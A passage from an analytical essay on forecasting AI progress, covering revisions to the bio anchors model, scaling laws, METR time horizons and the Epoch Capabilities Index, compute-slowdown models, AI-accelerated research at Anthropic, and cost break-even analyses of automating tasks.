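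Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes a more practical criticism from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the model, for all its detail, depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually meet any requirement, even one as large as evolution's. The blogger added, almost in passing, what turned out to be the more important point, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image recognition.

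### Davidson's revision and the corrected inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms before they can do everything, whereas Cotra's projections of prices and algorithms didn't depend on what AI could do along the way. His best guess was that a system able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do a fifth of them. As developers cross that gap, their systems do more of the research, so progress speeds up. According to Alexander, the revision brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the model's inputs.

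In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander's February 2026 review relies on that comparison. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their projections of spending and price-performance were fairly close. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated it at about 200%.

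The effect of growth rates this far apart is easy to calculate. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3's training compute and the medium-horizon anchor. The waiting time is

12 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

which is 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, AGI arrives around 2042 in one case and 2032 in the other.

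Most of those ten years come from algorithms. If algorithmic progress made up a factor of 1.3 in the expected growth of 3.6, physical compute made up the other 2.8. Epoch AI's figures are 3 for algorithms and 3.6 for physical compute (which happens to match the old forecast for effective compute). Correcting only the physical compute figure shortens the wait from 21.6 years to about 18, while correcting only the algorithms figure shortens it to about 13. If Epoch AI's figures are right, the forecast date was about a decade too late even though the hardware forecast was nearly right.

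Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, in a passage that Alexander quotes. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study of image recognition, which implies progress of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. This adjustment explains about a third of the error in her rate, and the rest came from the study's estimate. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and the gains from better algorithms tend to be larger for the most advanced models.

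Assuming constant growth rates simplifies the model considerably. Cotra assumed spending would rise about a thousandfold between AlphaStar and 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, so effective compute grew quickly at first and then by a factor of about 2.5 a year. She also limited the total gain from algorithms, to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithmic progress of 200% a year would reach that limit in a little over six years, so correcting the rate without raising the limit would make algorithmic progress stop in about 2026.

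The 10.7-year estimate is also less certain than it looks. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest that algorithms and data improve by 57% a year, and at that rate the twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that software improves by a factor of 10 a year, which would shorten the time to less than eight years.

### What the corrected date establishes

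With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters. Cotra predicted that AI would improve mainly through more compute and that its progress would be smooth enough to measure, when both claims were controversial. Alexander thinks that with one or two numbers corrected, her forecast would have looked remarkably farsighted six years later.

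Crox's new growth rates alone moved the date of full automation in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached a date of around 2030 by also lowering the compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², on the assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That percentage is a rough judgement about current systems and is not based on brains or evolution. The corrected date therefore partly reflects a new guess about the required compute, which the anchors were supposed to estimate.

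Alexander writes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning that many people who follow AI now expect something similar. No transformative system exists, so he is comparing one forecast with others. Some of those may not be independent of Cotra's model, because a number of forecasters have used versions of it to form their views. One of them recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2052 depending on who fills it in, it is only weak evidence for the model that one version agrees with current opinion.

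A rebuttal to Alexander soon after his review argued that the method itself was unsound. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give a total error of less than fivefold. But Cotra's anchors differ by up to 13 orders of magnitude, and the rebuttal treated the nematodes as a sign that the process for choosing anchors had become unrealistic. Alexander in effect replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same dates. He admits that this may have been luck.

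The choice of anchor affects the date even less at the higher growth rate. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if it started at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
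| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, any requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP gives a date between 2028 and 2035. A forecaster could have picked a number in that range at random and got a date that seems reasonable today. The plausibility of 2030 is therefore very weak evidence that brains, genomes or worms are a good guide to the compute AI needs. The 2030 date also depends on growth that probably can't last, since spending on chips is already growing more slowly.

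Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training, not the length of task a finished system can do. Alexander relies on the second meaning when he argues that experience has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people a few seconds and are still not transformative. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do some tasks that take people hours, which if anything suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra feared. Effective compute also won't reach the short-horizon anchor's median until about 2028, by the arithmetic in the table.

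The rebuttal's other main argument concerns the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress continued anyway, and the rebuttal presents this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, and extra inference compute does quickly become expensive. Still, the episode shows a weakness in the model, because forecasters can count almost any new technique as algorithmic progress after the fact. That makes it hard to say what observation would prove them wrong.

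The rebuttal also contains the premature claim that Yudkowsky won. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but he gave few numbers. Alexander's earlier review mentions one even-odds bet on 2030, which Yudkowsky did not offer entirely seriously. He also expected researchers to need a new paradigm, which has not happened so far.

The evidence best supports the part of Cotra's model that deals with hardware and money. She predicted the growth of spending and the fall in the price of compute reasonably well, several years ahead, when many people would have thought a billion-dollar training run absurd. Her model also made the right quantity explicit, so Crox could find and correct the error. But she entered the rates of progress as single numbers, and two years later Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. Had she used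 a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more than a 10% chance to dates around 2030, and readers would have seen how much the forecast depended on that one input.

The estimate of required compute will be easier to judge in the early 2030s if effective compute keeps growing at close to its recent rate. If effective compute passes 10³⁵ FLOP without a large effect on economic growth, the medium-horizon anchor will look too low. However, slow adoption could also explain the lack of a large effect, and Cotra assigned a probability of about one third to larger requirements.

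## Predicting abilities from training compute

Cotra had to guess how much compute a transformative system would need, because no such system existed. Other forecasters measure how the abilities of existing systems have risen with training compute, then extrapolate to the larger amounts of compute they expect in future. This avoids the comparison with biology, but it works only if the relationship between training compute and ability is stable.

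### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's error falls as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. The DeepMind researchers behind the Chinchilla rule published one of the best-known examples in 2022:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The first term, 1.69, is the floor. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

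Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it an error of 1.94, meaning that it typically assigned a probability of about 14% to the token that actually came next. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, training would take 100 times the compute and the error would fall to 1.81, or a probability of about 16%. The hundredfold increase halves the error above the floor. (The much smaller models that Gundlach and colleagues trained improved more slowly than this.)

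Forecasters can predict this error quite well before a training run, but they can't tell from an error of 1.81 whether a model can find a bug in a program. The error is an average over all kinds of text, while a task may depend on a few difficult decisions. In long tasks, improvements also compound, so a small, smooth improvement per step can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

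The forecaster needs a second formula that relates compute to success at tasks, and there is no theory for what shape it should have. Developers also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, which can greatly improve their performance at tasks without making them better at predicting ordinary text.

### Two measures of ability

Fitting that second formula requires a measure that covers both weak and strong models. Single benchmarks soon become too easy, so forecasters mostly use two measures with a wider range.

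The first is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

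Here t is the time the task takes a person, and s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, and it is much shorter.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

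The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines each AI model's scores on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, which puts AI models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

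| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | 126 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | 155 |

The horizons in the first four rows predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Both measures have risen since. Claude Fable 5 set an index record of 162.5 in June 2026, and METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a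 work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit METR's earlier trend.

### How reliable the measures are

METR has had a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so a model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few to show its limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 leaves open whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update includes much longer tasks, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable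 Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates.

Because there are so few long tasks, the choice of tasks strongly affects the estimated horizon. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

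Better results on short tasks can also lower the time horizon estimated from the fitted curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it and push the 50% point towards longer tasks.

The human times are noisy too. METR found that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high, and correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

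These problems affect the level of the horizon more than the date it reaches a given length. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, a forecast is wrong by only one doubling time. The trend is also fairly stable. Changing the set of tasks in January reduced the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so a tenfold increase would take about two months less.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from most work. They are self-contained, have clear goals, and have answers a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people whose times set the scale are a small, unrepresentative group. The lack of realism matters more for forecasting, especially if long tasks in real jobs are messier than short ones. If everyone in the group is slower than a typical professional by the same factor, the line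 shifts but its slope doesn't change.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work, so a forecast based on the software horizon applies only to software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The capabilities index depends less on any one set of tasks, but its scale has no natural meaning, so readers have to go back to the benchmarks behind it to learn what a ten-point gain allows a model to do. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 in one version and 153.1 in a later one. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the best models. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166, which covers nearly all of the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record holder.

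### From compute growth to horizon growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker asked how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They started from the observation that, up to 2025, the horizon and the compute OpenAI used for research and development (R&D) had each grown at a constant rate. They then made two assumptions.

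Their first assumption is that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute (training compute C times the algorithmic gain A):

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. The second assumption is that better algorithms come from experiments, so they depend on E, the compute that developers use to test ideas:

growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Growth here means the proportional rate of change, and k is a constant. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. Dividing by A^β represents improvements becoming harder to find as A grows.

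From the first assumption, the horizon's growth rate is

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second assumption links algorithms to compute. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, since otherwise the fraction would keep rising or falling. That requires λ × growth of E = β × growth of A, or

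growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If experimental compute starts growing at a different rate, algorithmic progress adjusts until this balance returns. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because they calculate that it takes only months at present rates.

They also assume that developers divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, which gives the main result:

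growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Since the horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. The effect is this large because slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

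The model's estimate of γ is about 0.45. Multiplying effective compute by ten therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

### The Llama and Qwen test

If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family of models built in the same way, and every family's line should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each contains models of several sizes made with nearly the same algorithms.

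They had 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude in training compute. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906).

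The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size and wasted some of its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to work out each model's text error, and then the least compute that could have achieved it. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

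This is reasonable evidence that γ is roughly constant within a family, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the levelling off remains. The test also doesn't address the second assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test can't show whether the same γ applies to them.

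### What a slowdown would do to the date

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on a projection of future compute. They estimated OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

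The date without a slowdown is easy to reproduce. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take about six more doublings, or roughly three and a half years at seven months each. Models would then succeed at one-month tasks half the time in early 2029. With the slowdown, the date moves to 2033.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer, because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. The ability to complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delays are also longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version of the model with a falling γ, a slowdown delays the ability to complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

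OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, which would delay the slowdown or make it milder. The projection is therefore more useful as an illustration of how strongly the date depends on compute than as a forecast for 2033.

The model also assumes that only experimental compute limits research on algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do the research could make a much larger difference, but the model rules out self-accelerating software progress on a fixed supply of chips.

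### The surprise from reasoning models

Events since 2024 have tested whether training compute predicts ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

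Since the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so the index should have continued its earlier trend if ability depended on compute in a fixed way and algorithms improved steadily.

In September 2024, the best model without reasoning scored about 133. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 143 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A forecaster who predicted the growth in training compute exactly but relied on the old relationship between compute and scores would have been about 20 points too low, or more than three years of progress at that rate.

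A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, while GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scores 137.6 in Epoch AI's table.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions against later results. For the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines predicted later results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

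The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on this kind of problem, which may explain the difference, although the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may be much weaker in other areas.

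The timing doesn't match perfectly either. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October of that year. Reasoning models are probably the main cause, but something may have changed earlier.

### The compute missing from the training series

People who forecast from hardware can reasonably reply that the usual series for training compute leaves out much of the compute that made these models better. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The series also excludes inference compute, which rose sharply because reasoning models generate far more text for each answer. If both grew quickly after 2024, ability may have followed total compute more closely than it followed the published series.

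This is probably part of the explanation, since *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* notes that reinforcement learning and inference compute rose at about the same time as abilities did. It is consistent with the general idea that compute drives ability, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because forecasters now have to project three kinds of compute with different returns, two of which lack a long public record. Inference compute is also a recurring cost, so a developer can't increase it as freely as training compute.

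If reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, the faster progress may be temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. Progress should then slow again, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

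Such a short doubling time is hard to reconcile with the model of Whitfill and colleagues. It implies that the horizon grows about tenfold a year. With γ at 0.45, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year. Training compute grows only 5-fold, so algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 30. That is within Epoch AI's very wide range of 2 to 50, but in the model it would require experimental compute to grow dozens of times over each year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold. Either reinforcement learning has raised γ, or something besides compute is speeding up the research.

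AI may be speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but warned that this figure was very uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

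Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

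labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. To double the rate of progress, researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive if compute stays fixed, but only twice as productive if compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is taken into account.

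His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute because he is referring to the compute used for experiments, E in the slowdown model. If he is right, hardware still limits progress, and forecasters have been tracking the wrong measure of compute. Only the developers know how much compute they use for experiments, so his estimate is hard to verify.

### Extrapolating ability directly

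A forecaster who can't find a stable relationship between compute and ability can ignore compute and extend the ability trend. The forecast date then depends mainly on which period of the trend the forecaster chooses to extend. A working month is about two doublings longer than a work week. So if models can already complete tasks that take a person a work week, and the length of those tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach one-month tasks in roughly seven months.

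| Assumption | Doubling time of the horizon | One-month tasks at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019–2025 trend continues | 7 months | 2029 |
| Compute slows as in OpenAI's 2025 projections | 7 months, then longer from about 2028 | 2033 |
| The trend reported in November 2026 continues | 3.6 months | first half of 2027 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies heavily on METR's trend. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems that, during 2027, take over all programming at leading developers and then improve themselves far beyond human ability. In early 2026, the group checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

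At 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the group also expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

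Even forecasts that start from ability depend on compute. The slope of METR's line reflects years in which compute grew very quickly, and extending it assumes that this growth will continue or that something else will replace it. The AI Futures Project states this assumption explicitly and adjusts for it. It is also more uncertain about how much ability a given amount of compute will produce than about how much compute there will be.

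METR's findings at Anthropic have since persuaded some forecasters to expect faster progress. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. He notes that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model could explain the progress in public models, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would require researchers to keep getting enough compute for their experiments as they become more productive. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

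Extrapolating the horizon also assumes that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data OpenAI released about its own research tasks. He finds that the tasks its models completed 80% of the time were far shorter than METR's trend implies, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. The data cover only five months at one company, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Still, the METR trend and OpenAI's data are compatible if messy tasks are much harder for models than tidy ones of the same length. In that case, models could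 complete one-month software tasks in 2027, as the latest trend suggests, years before they can reliably do a month of ordinary research.

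## Estimating when AI is cheaper than human work

A model that can do a month of programming will replace few programmers if running it costs more than paying them. Break-even analysis estimates when the full cost of using AI for a task falls below the cost of a person doing it, which gives a firm a financial reason to use AI. Moravec applied a rough version of this test when he argued that humanlike machines would make sense at about $1,000. Cheaper hardware affects integration most directly here, because it lowers the price of every run.

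### The break-even calculation

The run itself is only part of the cost. Somebody may have to check the output, and if it's wrong, a person may have to do the task after all. The firm also pays to set the system up, and it can spread that cost over all the tasks the system does. If checking catches every error, AI is cheaper when

run + checking + (1 − p) × person + set-up ÷ n < person

where "person" is the cost of a person doing the task, p is the chance that the AI succeeds and n is the number of tasks it does over its lifetime.

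Suppose an AI run costs $200, a person would do the task for $20, and the AI always succeeds and needs no set-up. The price of a run has to fall tenfold to match the person's. If it falls fivefold each year, that takes log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years. If each result also needs $15 of human checking, which doesn't get cheaper, the price of a run has to fall 40-fold, to $5, which takes about 2.3 years. With $20 of checking, AI never becomes cheaper, because even a free run would save nothing.

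Failures have a similar effect. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, redoing the failed tasks costs an average of $4 per task. With $15 of checking, AI is cheaper only once the run costs less than $1, which takes 3.3 years. At 75% success, AI never breaks even. For tasks at a model's 50% time horizon, a person must redo half of them, so a firm can save at most half of the person's cost before paying for any checking.

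Checking costs vary widely between tasks. A programmer can often test code automatically, whereas a lawyer may have to read a whole contract to find one bad clause. Checking could get cheaper if AI systems learn to do part of it reliably. But an undetected error can cost far more than the task itself.

### Computer vision, costed task by task

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed use of this method in *Beyond AI Exposure*, which covers visual tasks. They searched O*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks, and picked out 420 that a computer vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They then surveyed people who knew each task about how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job.

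The required accuracy largely determines how much training data a system needs, and therefore how much the data and training cost. Svanberg and colleagues added the cost of running the system, $1.77 million for engineers to build it, and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. They took the building and maintenance figures from an earlier case study and assumed the system would last five years. To estimate the cost of human work, they multiplied workers' pay by the task's share of their duties and by the number of such workers in the firm.

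One of their examples is a bakery considering a camera to spot spoiled ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year. Maintaining the system would cost about 17 times that. By the same figures, a firm would need roughly 200 bakers to justify the engineering costs alone. The computing to run the system would cost the small bakery only about $240 a year, so cheaper chips would barely affect its decision.

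Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of US jobs outside farming included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the work that computer vision might do, measured by pay. These estimates depend strongly on set-up costs and on how many workers each system replaces.

| Scenario | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
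|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own systems | 23% |
| The same, but AI does work worth twice as much as the worker's | 30% |
| Each firm needs only a small engineering team, and data and compute are free | 49% |
| One system for each task serves the whole US economy | 88% |

Even with free compute, then, about half of the exposed work is not worth automating if every firm has to hire its own engineers.

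Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how quickly the share of exposed work worth automating would grow if the total cost of a system fell. The share would reach half by 2026 if the cost halved every year, but would still be below half in 2042 if the cost fell by only 10% a year. Their main estimate has computing costs falling by 22% a year, but data and engineering costs may not fall as fast, and the costs that fall most slowly will make up a growing part of the total. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes automation in two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and then progress slows because automating the rest requires much lower costs or new business models.

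General-purpose models may have made the 23% figure too low. When a model can do a task without special training, its developer can spread the fixed costs over all its customers, as in the 88% scenario. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would replace specialised ones, partly because firms keep their images private and partly because they expected progress to slow. The second reason looks weaker because general models have improved faster since 2024, though the best evidence for this comes from programming and mathematics. But a firm that buys a general model still has to pay to connect it to its own cameras, records and staff, and costs of this kind hold the third scenario to 49%.

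The estimates have technical weaknesses too. About 40% of the tasks require more than 95% accuracy, and the data behind the cost formula stop there, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. They also judged the complexity of each task themselves, because their survey respondents couldn't do so reliably.

### What exposure indices leave out

Most earlier estimates of AI's effect on work used exposure indices. To build one, researchers rate tasks or skills by whether AI could plausibly do or help with them, then add up the ratings for each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, for example, estimated in 2023 that language models could at least partially automate about 50% of tasks.

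Exposure indices don't include costs. A task that AI can do counts as equally exposed whether a run costs a cent or a million dollars, so an index can't be used to estimate when AI will become cheaper than human work. Many indices also combine tasks that AI could take over completely with tasks where it would only help. Exposure indices help identify work that AI might affect, but treating exposure as a forecast of automation usually gives too early a date. Of the jobs that Svanberg and colleagues counted as exposed to computer vision, more than three quarters had no task worth automating.

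Adding costs has so far improved predictions of job losses only slightly. Svanberg and colleagues tested how well their measures and eight earlier sets explained the risk of unemployment in US occupations between 2010 and 2020. Theirs explained 10.9% of the variation, and the best of the others explained 10.7%. That is a respectable result for measures that covered only computer vision, but it left about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

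### When partial automation is cheapest

The bakery example assumes that the firm automates a task either fully or not at all. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. Each further gain in accuracy takes more data and compute than the last, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The firm should stop paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, and have people handle whatever the system can't.

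Li and colleagues applied this to the same 420 vision tasks, with a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. They found that firms acting alone would automate work worth about 11% of the exposed pay, mostly through partial automation. If many firms use the same system, the share rises sharply and the system usually does most of the task.

Li and colleagues argue that this division of work may be permanent. If they are right, AI may never become cheaper than people at a whole task. But their costs come from training specialised vision systems, and if accuracy became much cheaper, the best level of automation would be closer to full automation.

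### How fast the price of AI output falls

To estimate when AI will become cheaper than human work, a forecaster needs to know how fast the price of AI work of a given quality is falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software result is the least certain because it covers only 19 models.

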